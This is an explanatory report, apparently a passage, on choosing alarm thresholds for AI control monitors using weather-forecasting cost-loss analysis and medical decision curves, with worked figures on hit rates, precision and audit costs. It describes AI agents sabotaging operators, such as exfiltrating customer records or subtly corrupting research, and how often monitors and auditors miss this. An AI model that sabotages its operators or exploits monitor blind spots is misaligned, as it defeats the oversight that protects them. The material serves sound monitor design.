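# Choosing alarm thresholds for AI control monitors with cost-loss analysis

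## What does a monitor decide, and what do its error rates mean?

AI control is a branch of AI safety that designs safeguards meant to work even if the AI they constrain is working against its operators. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists measures including monitoring an agent's reasoning, requiring human approval for consequential actions and restricting access to sensitive resources.

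Someone has to decide which of a monitor's warnings deserve a response. A low alarm threshold gives reviewers too many false alarms, while a high one lets harmful actions through. Meteorologists have long studied the same trade-off with the cost-loss model, in which a person who hears a forecast of bad weather compares the cost of taking precautions with the loss they would prevent. Decision analysts have a related theory, the value of information, for working out how much it is worth to see a signal before choosing. Both theories fit AI monitors with few changes, but no published work appears to have fully applied them there. Any figure for an AI monitor in this report that has no named source is therefore calculated from stated assumptions.

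### From score to audit

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's software issues a command to copy customer records to an outside server. A monitor reads the command. It might be a small classifier, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that operators now commonly use a second language model, which reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Either kind of monitor outputs a suspicion score. For example, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) use a scale from 1 to 10 in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* and average several scores from the same monitor.

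The monitor flags an action if its score is above a threshold the operator chose in advance. The flagged action is then audited, which is a slower, more expensive and more reliable check, usually done by a person. If the score is below the threshold, the action goes through and nobody looks at it again.

Real systems are often more elaborate. A detection may trigger automated safeguards instead of human review, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes, and companies run several monitors in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a chain that starts with probes on the model's internal activations, continues with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ends with a human response. The simple picture still applies at each step, since one can treat any step as the monitor, with its own threshold, and the next step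 as the audit.

The monitor ranks actions by how suspicious they look, and whoever sets the threshold decides how far down the ranking to audit.

### The two-by-two table

Once the threshold is in place, every action falls into one of four cells. "Sabotage" here means a harmful action that the AI system takes against its operator's intentions. "Honest" covers everything else, clumsy work and innocent mistakes included. Write *s* for the share of all actions that are sabotage, *H* for the share of sabotage that the monitor flags, and *F* for the share of honest actions that it flags. The cells then hold these shares of all actions:

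| | Sabotage | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Hit: *sH* | False alarm: (1 − *s*)*F* |
| **Not flagged** | Miss: *s*(1 − *H*) | Correct pass: (1 − *s*)(1 − *F*) |

Weather forecasters use the same table. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, works through an invented year in which forecasters predicted rain on 120 days and dry weather on the other 245. It rained on 82 of the days when they predicted rain and on 23 of the days when they predicted dry weather. With rain in place of sabotage, the five quantities that matter are as follows.

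| Quantity | Meaning | Formula | Rain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all actions that are sabotage | *s* | 105/365 = 29% |
| Hit rate | Share of sabotage that the monitor flags | *H* | 82/105 = 78% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of honest actions that the monitor flags | *F* | 38/260 = 15% |
| Precision | Share of flagged actions that are sabotage | *sH* / [*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*] | 82/120 = 68% |
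| Residual rate | Share of unflagged actions that are sabotage | *s*(1 − *H*) / [*s*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *F*)] | 23/245 = 9% |

Machine-learning papers usually call the hit rate "recall" or the "true-positive rate", and the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate". Each of these is calculated within one column of the two-by-two table and measures how often the monitor raises a flag, given what was really there. Precision and the residual rate are each calculated within one row and measure how often there was really something to catch, given what the monitor did. These are easy to mix up, especially because forecasters also use a false-alarm *ratio*, the share of warnings that prove wrong. In the rain example, that ratio is 32%, while the false-alarm *rate* is 15%. The two can differ greatly when the event is rare, so a monitor may flag only 1% of honest actions and still be wrong nearly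 every time it flags something.

Overall accuracy can't replace any of these. The forecasting guide notes that accuracy largely reflects performance on the most common category. If one action in a thousand is sabotage, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

The rates also depend on what counts as one case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that a harmless task may give the monitor many chances to raise an alarm. If each chance has a 5% false-alarm rate and the chances are independent, a harmless task with ten chances triggers at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who audits whole tasks but uses the false-alarm rate for single actions would expect far too few audits. From here on, a case is a single action, and the operator pays for one audit per flagged action.

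### The ROC curve and the area under it

The pair of error rates depends on the threshold. In a made-up example, a monitor scores fourteen actions from 0 to 100. The four sabotage actions score 92, 81, 64 and 38, and the ten honest ones score 85, 70, 55, 47, 40, 31, 26, 18, 12 and 5.

| Flag scores above | Hits (of 4) | False alarms (of 10) | *H* | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
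| 80 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 20% |
| 35 | 4 | 5 | 100% | 50% |

Each row is an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots *H* on the vertical axis against *F* on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. The curve for a monitor that scored actions at random would follow the diagonal between these corners, and the curve for a perfect monitor would go straight up the left side and then along the top.

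The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen sabotage action outscores a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. The four sabotage actions and ten honest ones form 4 × 10 = 40 pairs. The sabotage action with a score of 92 outscores all ten honest actions, the one with 81 outscores nine, the one with 64 outscores eight, and the one with 38 outscores five. The sabotage action therefore has the higher score in 32 of the 40 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scoring would give 0.5.

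In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert human researcher stood in for a misaligned AI, carrying out ten AI-safety experiments honestly and then producing twelve sabotaged versions. Human auditors with AI assistance had 90 minutes to review each one and estimate the probability that it was sabotaged. Treating those probabilities as scores gives an AUROC of 0.59, not significantly better than chance. With the threshold at 54%, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged research and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest research. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised the hit rate to 82% and the false-alarm rate to 73%.

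An AUROC summarises a whole ROC curve, but an operator works at only one point on it. Curves with quite different shapes can have the same area under them, and *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves*, a paper on medical tests, shows three that do. Gao objects that the area averages over many thresholds that no alarm policy would use.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

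If we replace each honest action in the fourteen-action example with a hundred copies, we have 1,000 honest actions and still four sabotage actions. At a threshold of 60, the monitor still flags three of the four sabotage actions and 20% of the honest ones, so *H* and *F* don't change. The AUROC doesn't change either, because 3,200 wins out of 4,000 pairs is still 0.80. But the three flagged sabotage actions are now alongside 200 flagged honest ones instead of two, so precision drops from 60% to 1.5%. The residual rate also drops, from one in nine to one in 801, because sabotage is rarer.

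Odds make the dependence plain:

precision / (1 − precision) = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × (*H* / *F*)

The odds that a flagged action is sabotage equal the base-rate odds of sabotage multiplied by *H*/*F*, which depends on the operating point and is 3.75 in the example. If sabotage becomes a hundred times rarer relative to honest work and the operating point stays the same, the odds that a flagged action is sabotage also fall a hundredfold.

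Shenoy and colleagues do this calculation for their own auditors. If only 1% of research were sabotaged, and the auditors' error rates stayed as measured, about 1.6% of the audits that ended in suspicion would involve real sabotage. In an even mix of sabotaged and honest research, the error rates at the 54% threshold imply a precision of about 62%. Precision is lower in the 1% case because the same error rates apply to a much larger share of honest research, which produces more false alarms.

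People disagree about whether to judge a monitor for rare events by a measure that ignores the base rate. Some think such a measure makes the monitor look better than it is, and prefer measures based on precision. Yuan, Su and Zhu (2015), in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests*, compare the AUROC with one of these, the average positive predictive value, for screening programmes where few people have the disease. Its weights, unlike the AUROC's, include the prevalence. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), by contrast, defends the AUROC because it has the same probabilistic meaning however imbalanced the classes are. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) adds that the area under the precision-recall curve has no clear interpretation, and that ranking measures were never meant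 to reflect the costs of different errors. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because misuse is common in a benchmark but rare in the world.

The second camp's approach seems better for setting a threshold. The base rate matters a great deal, but a summary that already includes it is hard to reuse when the base rate changes. It's cleaner to keep *s*, *H* and *F* separate and combine them with the costs at the end.

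The copying exercise assumes that the added honest actions are the same as the originals, whereas a real deployment brings new ones. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, which also concerns medical tests, states that sensitivity and specificity (*H* and 1 − *F*) stay fixed as prevalence changes only if disease status is the sole variable that affects the test result. The forecasting guide describes the hit rate as very sensitive to how often the event occurs, presumably because forecasting rain in a dry climate is a different problem from forecasting it in a wet one. Rare sabotage might likewise differ in kind from the sabotage in a test set. The base rate isn't part of the definitions of *H* and *F*, but it can change together with things that affect them.

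### Two ways to choose a threshold

One approach is to minimise expected cost. Let *C* be the cost of an audit and *L* the loss that the audit averts when the action is sabotage. The expected cost per action is then

*C* × [*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*] + *L* × *s*(1 − *H*)

where the bracket is the share of actions that go to audit. Lowering the threshold increases spending on audits and reduces the loss from misses. The best threshold is the one where the total is lowest, which under the cost-loss rule means auditing an action when the probability that it is sabotage exceeds *C*/*L*.

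The other approach is to maximise hits within an audit budget. The operator can audit at most a share *b* of all actions, so it chooses the threshold that gives the largest *H* while keeping *sH* + (1 − *s*)*F* at or below *b*. In practice, the operator lowers the threshold until the alarms fill the auditors' time.

Gao describes both approaches, which are to maximize hits under a ceiling on false alarms or to maximize declared benefits minus declared costs. Gao uses the ceiling because the experiments did not measure the cost of a false alarm. Pramod and colleagues also use a ceiling, reporting the hit rate while the false alarm rate *F* stays below 10%. This limits false alarms rather than audits. The two limits are nearly the same when sabotage is rare, because almost every flagged action is honest, but they differ on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful.

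Setting an audit budget requires only a headcount, whereas minimising cost requires figures for *s*, *C* and *L*, which nobody knows well. But a team that can audit 1% of actions will audit 1% whether sabotage is one action in a hundred or one in a billion. A budget doesn't show whether the last audit was worth its cost, or whether another auditor would have been worth hiring.

### The running example

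One invented deployment will serve for the calculations from here on.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 |
| Sabotage among them | 10 |
| Base rate, *s* | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of one audit, *C* | $100 |
| Loss averted when the audited action is sabotage, *L* | $1 million |
| AUROC of the monitor | 0.95 |
| Scores of honest actions | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Scores of sabotage | Normal, mean 2.33, standard deviation 1 |

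Honest and sabotage scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the sabotage mean 2.33 standard deviations higher. At a threshold *t* standard deviations above the honest mean, the false-alarm rate is *F* = Φ(−*t*) and the hit rate is *H* = Φ(2.33 − *t*), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The AUROC is the chance that a random sabotage score exceeds a random honest one. The difference between the two scores is normal, with mean 2.33 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2.33/√2) = 0.95.

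That is a good monitor by published standards, but not an unprecedented one. Pramod and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.99 for their best approach on two kinds of misuse, and Gao reports 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks. Subtle sabotage is harder to detect. The best AI auditor that Shenoy and colleagues tested on their research projects reached 0.74. The bell curves are a convenient assumption that fixes the exact shape of the ROC curve, including its far left end, where false alarms are very rare. A real monitor with the same AUROC could do much better or much worse there.

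*L* is the loss that an audit averts. If an act of sabotage would do damage *D* and an audit stops it with probability *p*, then *L* = *pD*, which is less than *D* if auditors sometimes miss sabotage. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors fully identified the specific flaw in only 17% of their opportunities. If *p* were that low, an *L* of $1 million would correspond to damage of almost $6 million. The 17% figure shows that *p* can be far below one, but it is unlikely to be typical, because those auditors had to find deliberate flaws in entire research projects and checking a single command should be easier.

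Auditing late also lowers *L*. Pramod and colleagues observe that nobody can recall data once it has leaked, so auditing the customer-records command an hour after it ran would avert much less loss than auditing it before it ran. Auditors also sometimes block honest work, and *C* should include the expected cost of that along with the auditor's time.

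## When is it worth acting on an imperfect warning?

Meteorologists began weighing the costs and losses of acting on forecasts about a century ago. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces this approach to two 1922 papers on yes-or-no forecasts, by Anders Ångström and E. G. Bilham. The usual cost-loss model, which uses probabilities, apparently dates from a 1950 paper by J. C. Thompson. In 1977 Allan Murphy defined a measure of how much of a perfect forecast's benefit a real forecast delivers. According to Wilks, nobody seems to have used it until he and David Richardson each rediscovered it more than twenty years later. Richardson's version first appeared as a memorandum of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998).

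### The cost-loss rule

Someone has to decide whether to audit one action, knowing that it is sabotage with probability *p*. The expenses are:

| | Sabotage | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | *C* | *C* |
| **Don't audit** | *L* | 0 |

Auditing costs *C* either way. Not auditing costs *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so *pL* on average. Auditing is cheaper when *C* < *pL*, which is the same as

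*p* > *C*/*L* = *r*

*Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) credits this rule to Thompson and Glenn Brier, who published it in 1955. The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs, *r*. In the running example, *r* is $100 / $1 million, or 1 in 10,000. An action with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being sabotage has an expected loss of $200, so it is worth the $100 audit. At 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is $20, so it's better to let the action through.

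That ratio is very low by the standards of weather forecasting. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects published estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The lowest of these is a hundred times the ratio in the running example.

### Four expenses and the relative value

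The rule covers a single action. To judge a monitor, an operator has to compare what whole policies cost over many actions.

| Policy | Expected expense per action | Running example, all 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Never audit | *sL* | $10 million |
| Always audit | *C* | $100 million |
| Audit what the monitor flags | *C*[*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*] + *Ls*(1 − *H*) | Depends on the threshold |
| Audit the sabotage and nothing else | *sC* | $1,000 |

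Without a monitor, the operator's best choice is the cheaper of the two fixed policies. That means never auditing if *s* < *r* and always auditing if *s* > *r*. In the running example, never auditing is ten times cheaper. A perfect monitor would bring the expense down to *sC*. The relative value *V* is the share of that possible saving that the real monitor achieves:

*V* = (cheaper fixed policy − monitor) / (cheaper fixed policy − perfect monitor)

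A perfect monitor has *V* = 1. Acting on a monitor with *V* = 0 saves the operator nothing compared with ignoring it, and acting on one with negative *V* leaves the operator worse off.

Dividing every expense by *L* leaves only *s*, *r*, *H* and *F*. Suppose first that *s* < *r*, so that the fixed policy is never to audit, at an expense of *s*. The saving from using the monitor is

*s* − *r*[*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*] − *s*(1 − *H*) = *sH*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *s*)*Fr*

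and the saving from a perfect monitor is *s* − *sr* = *s*(1 − *r*). Dividing one by the other gives

*V* = *H* − *F* × [(1 − *s*)/*s*] × [*r*/(1 − *r*)]  (for *s* ≤ *r*)

The hit rate is the operator's gain, and the remaining term is what false alarms subtract from it. The first bracket is the number of honest actions for each act of sabotage. The second is the cost of a false alarm, *C*, divided by the net gain from a hit, *L* − *C*. In the running example the brackets multiply to about ten, so each percentage point of false alarm rate cancels about ten points of hit rate.

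If *s* > *r*, the fixed policy is to audit everything, at an expense of *r*. The same steps then give

*V* = (1 − *F*) − (1 − *H*) × [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *r*)/*r*]  (for *s* ≥ *r*)

Here the monitor's contribution is to spare honest actions from an audit, and its misses are what count against it.

### Where the value peaks and where it disappears

Hold the monitor and the base rate fixed and let *r* vary, as it would among operators with different costs. When *r* is above *s*, the first formula applies. The factor *r*/(1 − *r*) grows with *r*, so *V* falls as *r* rises. When *r* is below *s*, the second formula applies. The factor (1 − *r*)/*r* shrinks as *r* grows, so *V* rises with *r*. The peak must therefore be at *r* = *s*. There the brackets cancel, and both formulas reduce to

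*V* = *H* − *F*

The operator has the most to gain from a monitor when *r* = *s*, because the two fixed policies then cost the same and the base rate doesn't help in choosing between them. Forecasters call *H* − *F* the Peirce skill score or the Kuipers score, and medical statisticians call it the Youden index.

The range of *r* over which *V* is positive is easiest to find by asking where two policies differ. Auditing the flagged actions and auditing nothing lead to the same result for every unflagged action, so only the flagged ones matter. Each costs *C* to audit, and the audit averts *L* with a probability equal to the precision. The monitor therefore beats never auditing exactly when

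precision > *r*

Compared with auditing everything, the monitor makes a difference only to unflagged actions. Skipping one saves *C* and loses *L* with a probability equal to the residual rate. The monitor beats always auditing exactly when

residual rate < *r*

*V* is positive only if the monitor beats both fixed policies, so *r* must lie between the residual rate and the precision. For any monitor with *H* > *F*, the base rate also lies between them, so this range of *r* includes the point where *V* peaks. Misses exclude some values of *r* near 0, and false alarms exclude some near 1. Wilks attributes the general point to Thompson, who showed in 1952 that any imperfect yes/no forecast has negative value for some users.

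The fable of the shepherd boy illustrates the first condition. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith treat it as a cost-loss problem, where *C* is the cost to the villagers of running up the hill and *L* is their loss if a wolf attacks while they stay at home. They suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. In the story he raises two or three false alarms before the wolf comes. If that was his usual record, a third or a quarter of his cries were genuine, and the villagers should have kept coming as long as *C* was less than a quarter of *L*.

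### Finley's tornado forecasts

The most famous test case, a set of tornado forecasts from 1884, is older than the cost-loss model. From March to May that year, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools these forecasts into one table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
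|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6% overall. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce replied to Finley later that year in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share *i* of the predictions and that someone guessing at random had made the rest. If the guesser predicts a tornado with probability *q*, the hit rate is *H* = *i* + (1 − *i*)*q* and the false-alarm rate is *F* = (1 − *i*)*q*, so *i* = *H* − *F*. Finley's hit rate was 28/51, or 54.9%, and his false-alarm rate was 72/2,752, or 2.6%, so *i* was 0.523. This is also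 the largest relative value that any user could get from the forecasts, though he could not have known that. Peirce added a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth.

Finley's precision was 28/100 = 0.28, and the residual rate was 23/2,703 = 0.0085. By the conditions above, his forecasts had value for anyone whose cost-loss ratio was between those two numbers. For example, suppose each unprotected tornado costs a user $1,000, and let the cost of protection vary.

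| *r* | Never protect | Always protect | Follow Finley | Perfect forecasts | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $51,000 | $14,015 | $23,500 | $255 | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | $51,000 | $28,030 | $24,000 | $510 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | $51,000 | $140,150 | $28,000 | $2,550 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | $51,000 | $560,600 | $43,000 | $10,200 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | $51,000 | $1,401,500 | $73,000 | $25,500 | −0.86 |

A user who can protect for $5 should always protect, because the 23 tornadoes that Finley missed would cost more than all the unnecessary protection. A user who has to pay $500 should never protect, because responding to his 72 false alarms would be too expensive. For a range of costs in between, following Finley's forecasts is cheaper than always protecting or never protecting.

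Gilbert's objection is correct for a user with *r* = 0.5. A false alarm wastes *C*, and a miss costs *L* − *C* more than protecting would have. Counting correct forecasts treats these errors as equally bad, which is right only if *C* is half of *L*. For that user, never forecasting a tornado is the better policy, with 51 errors against Finley's 95. But most people who worry about tornadoes would accept a false alarm that cost more than half of what they'd lose through a miss.

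*Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) describes a change to Finley's forecasts that shows how accuracy can mislead. Finley predicted almost twice as many tornadoes as observers reported. He could have corrected this by flipping a coin each time he was about to predict one, and keeping the prediction only on heads. That would leave about 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses. Accuracy would rise to 97.4%, since most of the discarded warnings were false. But at *r* = 0.05, the user's costs would rise from $28,000 to $39,550, and *V* would fall by half.

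Stephenson also warns that Finley's skill doesn't prove that the forecasts had value for anyone. Users with cost-loss ratios between 0.0085 and 0.28 would have gained from them, but there may not have been many such users. A tornado somewhere in a district would miss nearly every farm in it. For a single farmer, *L* is the average loss given a tornado in the district, which might be a thousandth of the farm's value, so even cheap protection could have a ratio above 0.28. A relief service covering the whole district would have had more use for the forecasts. An operator should define *L* for an AI monitor in the same way, as the loss averted, averaged over everything that counts as sabotage, rather than as the worst-case loss.

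The counts are also uncertain. Finley thought his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, and Stephenson suspects this explains most of the apparent overforecasting. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported, in which case the precision was higher than 28%. Some of the 2,680 forecasts of no tornado that were counted as correct may have been misses, which would make the residual rate higher.

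### Why a probability serves more users than a yes or no

Finley gave every user the same answer, so each had to follow him or ignore him. Modern forecasting centres can do better by running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. They use the share of runs in this set, called an ensemble, that produce the event as its probability. Each user can then choose how high the probability must be before they act.

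Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* (Ensemble Prediction System), tested this on ECMWF's forecasts, made six days ahead, of temperatures well above or below normal in Europe in January and February 1998. A single run of the model, used as a yes/no forecast, had clear skill for all four temperature events he looked at, but its value depended heavily on the user's cost-loss ratio. Above a ratio of about 0.6, none of the four forecasts was worth following, and below 0.1 only the forecasts of the larger anomalies were. With the ensemble's probabilities, most users gained something if they chose their threshold well. A user with a ratio of 0.1 got 40% of the value of perfect forecasts by acting whenever the probability of unusual warmth reached 10%, but nothing by waiting until it passed 50%.

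His later results, for forecasts of rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02, have the same pattern. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the possible value from the single run, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. The ensemble was worth more to every user and had value over a much wider range of ratios.

An ensemble lets users choose their own thresholds, and it also contains information that a single run lacks. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page from the US weather service, compares 14 runs of a coarse model with one run of a finer model that needed similar computing power. One day ahead, the single run was better only for users with cost-loss ratios between roughly 0.2 and 0.5. From three days ahead, every user did better with the ensemble, even those for whom the single run's implied threshold was exactly right, so the freedom to choose a threshold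 can't fully explain the ensemble's advantage.

Wilks uses an invented example to isolate that freedom. A forecaster issues probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They are all accurate, so the event follows 10% of the 10% forecasts, 20% of the 20% forecasts and so on. The base rate is 30%. Wilks then converts the forecasts into yes/no warnings, so only the format differs. The ranges below follow from his figures and the two conditions on *r*.

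| Format | Residual rate | Precision | Users who gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning at 30% or more | 0.065 | 0.587 | *r* from 0.065 to 0.587 |
| Warning at 50% or more | 0.126 | 0.707 | *r* from 0.126 to 0.707 |
| Probabilities | | | Every *r* between 0 and 1 |

Wilks points out that a forecaster who issues only warnings, rather than probabilities, in effect makes the decision for users without knowing their costs. A company that sells a monitor with a built-in alarm does the same to its customers. A single threshold may not be enough even within one deployment. If an audit costs $100, an action that could do $1 million of avertible damage is worth auditing once the probability of that damage reaches 1 in 10,000, while an action that could do only $10,000 of damage is not worth auditing until the probability reaches 1 in 100. An operator who keeps the monitor's score, and not just its alarm,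 can apply both thresholds.

The score has to correspond to a probability, though, and a suspicion score of 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80% chance of sabotage. Richardson recommends correcting unreliable forecasts by relabelling them. For example, if rain follows only 20% of forecasts of a 40% chance, users should read 40% as 20%. An operator could do the same for a monitor, given enough past actions with each score and a reliable record of which were sabotage.

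Users with low cost-loss ratios also need forecasts that distinguish between small probabilities. A 50-run ensemble cannot give a probability between 0% and 2%, which matters a great deal to a user who acts at 1% but hardly at all to one who acts at 30%. Richardson found, in an idealised study of an event with a base rate of 1%, that users with low ratios could benefit from ensembles of several hundred runs, whereas about 50 were enough for most other purposes. A monitor that sorts actions into ten levels of suspicion has a similar limitation if the operator's threshold falls inside one of the levels.

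No single measure of skill captures all this. For one set of forecasts of heavy rain, with a base rate of 2%, Richardson reports a Brier skill score of only 0.06 and a score based on the area under the ROC curve of 0.65. The Brier skill score is based on the squared differences between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Both scores are zero for a forecast with no skill and one for a perfect forecast. They differ because the Brier skill score equals the overall value to a group of users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios, most of whom have no use for forecasts of such a rare event. The ROC score is close to the maximum value, about 0.6, which only users with ratios near 0.02 can get. A user who knows their ratio should use the value at that ratio instead of either score.

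### Partial protection and aversion to risk

The model so far assumes that acting costs the same whether or not the event happens, and that only average expense matters. Richardson relaxes both assumptions. If each of the four combinations of action and outcome has its own expense, the threshold becomes

*x* / (*x* + *y*)

where *x* is the extra expense of acting when there was no event, and *y* is the net gain from acting when there was one. In the simple model, *x* = *C* and *y* = *L* − *C*, which gives *C*/*L* again. Audits that miss some sabotage have a smaller *y* and so a higher threshold, which the running example already reflects because *L* counts only the loss averted. The formulas for *V* keep their form, with the new ratio in place of *r*.

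Risk aversion lowers the threshold. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt a company, the company might rather pay $100 than accept a 1 in 50,000 chance of that loss, even though the expected loss is only $20. Its threshold is then at most 1 in 50,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 you get by dividing $100 by $1 million. Richardson suggests finding the threshold by asking people about such choices directly, so that nobody has to put a price on the outcomes. This could suit AI sabotage better than dollar estimates, since the worst outcomes are hard to price. But people would have to state preferences about very small probabilities, and it's doubtful that they can do so consistently.

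Carter tested a cautious strategy in which operators with little capital protect more often than the cost-loss rule recommends. On rain forecasts for Boston, the cost-loss rule was cheaper for most cost-loss ratios, as one would expect, because the cautious operator pays extra to avoid a run of bad luck.

The model also treats each decision as separate, an assumption that is harder to remove. Wilks notes that many real decisions come in sequences. A frost can destroy a crop only once, so protecting it tonight is worth less if it will probably freeze tomorrow anyway. With an AI system, acting now may instead be worth more because of what follows. If catching one act of sabotage leads the operator to shut the system down, the first hit also averts all the later losses, and *L* for that audit is much larger than the damage from a single action.

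### The same calculation in medicine

Doctors face the same choice when a test or a statistical model suggests that a patient may have a disease. Treating a healthy patient does some harm, and leaving a sick one untreated does more. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for such cases in 2006. It plots a model's "net benefit" against the probability at which a doctor would treat, which is the medical name for *r*. In the notation used here,

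net benefit = *sH* − (1 − *s*)*F* × [*r*/(1 − *r*)]

This is the share of patients whom the doctor rightly treats, minus the share whom the doctor wrongly treats, with the second share weighted by the harm of an unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of a necessary one. Dividing it by *s* gives the formula for *V* when *s* ≤ *r*. When *s* > *r*, you first subtract the net benefit of treating everybody, because that policy is then the baseline. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* (Dudbridge, 2020) gives the same two formulas under the name "relative utility".

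Multiplying net benefit by *L* − *C* gives the average saving per case compared with never acting. For Finley's forecasts at *r* = 0.05, net benefit is 0.00864. Multiplying that by $950 and by 2,803 forecasts gives a total saving of $23,000, which is the difference between the $51,000 and the $28,000 in the table of Finley's users.

The two fields even share an ancestor. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, note that the benefit from which Vickers and his colleagues started is the profit per prediction that Peirce proposed in his reply to Finley. They also explain how to find the best operating point on a ROC curve. Moving along the curve is worthwhile as long as the gain in *H* exceeds the gain in *F* times the two brackets in the formula for *V*. The best point is therefore where the slope of the curve equals

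[(1 − *s*)/*s*] × [*r*/(1 − *r*)]

If *r* = *s*, the required slope is 1, so the best point is the one with the largest *H* − *F*. Researchers often choose that point whatever the costs are. Rousson and Zumbrunn show how this can go wrong, using data on 4,658 people from a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. For doctors with thresholds from about 0.15 to 0.5, the fuller prediction model was better than treating everybody or nobody, as long as each doctor treated the patients whose predicted risk exceeded that doctor's own threshold. When the cutoff was instead fixed at 0.306, which maximised *H* − *F*, the advantage quickly disappeared as doctors' own thresholds moved away from that value.

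Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, restates net benefit in terms of precision:

net benefit = share flagged × (precision − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Under this formula, net benefit is positive exactly when precision exceeds *r*, which is the first of the two conditions on *r*. An operator shouldn't simply aim for the highest precision, because net benefit is the margin of precision over *r* multiplied by the share of actions flagged. Raising the threshold usually increases the margin but reduces the share. A parallel formula compares the model with treating everybody, in which the margin is *r* minus the residual rate.

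Earlier work had shown that a model whose predicted risks match the observed frequencies does no worse, on average, than either fixed policy. Hoessly points out that a weaker condition is enough at a given threshold, namely that the event is more common than *r* among the flagged cases and less common than *r* among the rest. An operator with one threshold could therefore check a monitor by estimating two rates, without turning every score into an accurate probability.

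The two conditions fail for different reasons. If a model underestimates risks, some cases that deserve action stay below the threshold. The residual rate may then exceed *r*, which makes using the model worse than always acting. This is most likely when *r* is below the base rate. If the model overestimates risks, harmless cases cross the threshold and lower the flagged group's precision. Once precision falls below *r*, never acting would be better. Hoessly expects this mainly when *r* is above the base rate, as in the running example, where *r* is ten times *s*.

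## Why can a monitor that ranks actions well still add no value?

In the running example, the cost-loss ratio is ten times the base rate, so an operator without a monitor should audit nothing. If the operator adds a monitor and sets its threshold to flag 1% of honest actions, it catches half of the sabotage in the bell-curve model. A million actions then produce about 10,000 false alarms and five hits, for a precision of 0.05%. Despite this low precision, *V* is 0.40, because the audits cost $1 million and avert $5 million in losses. With a different loss or base rate, the same monitor at the same threshold could add no value.

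### The two zones of no value

At this threshold, auditors check about 2,000 flagged actions for each act of sabotage they find, at a cost of $200,000. If *L* is below $200,000, the audits cost more than they save, and the operator should audit nothing. The other five acts of sabotage are among the 990,000 unflagged actions. Auditing all of these would cost $99 million, or about $20 million for each act found. If *L* is above about $20 million, even the unflagged actions are worth auditing, so the operator should audit everything. Acting on the flags beats both fixed policies only if *L* is between these two figures. The same two conditions limited who could use Finley's tornado forecasts, and here *r* is $100/*L*.

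The limits depend heavily on the base rate. The table keeps *H* at 50%, *F* at 1% and the cost of an audit at $100.

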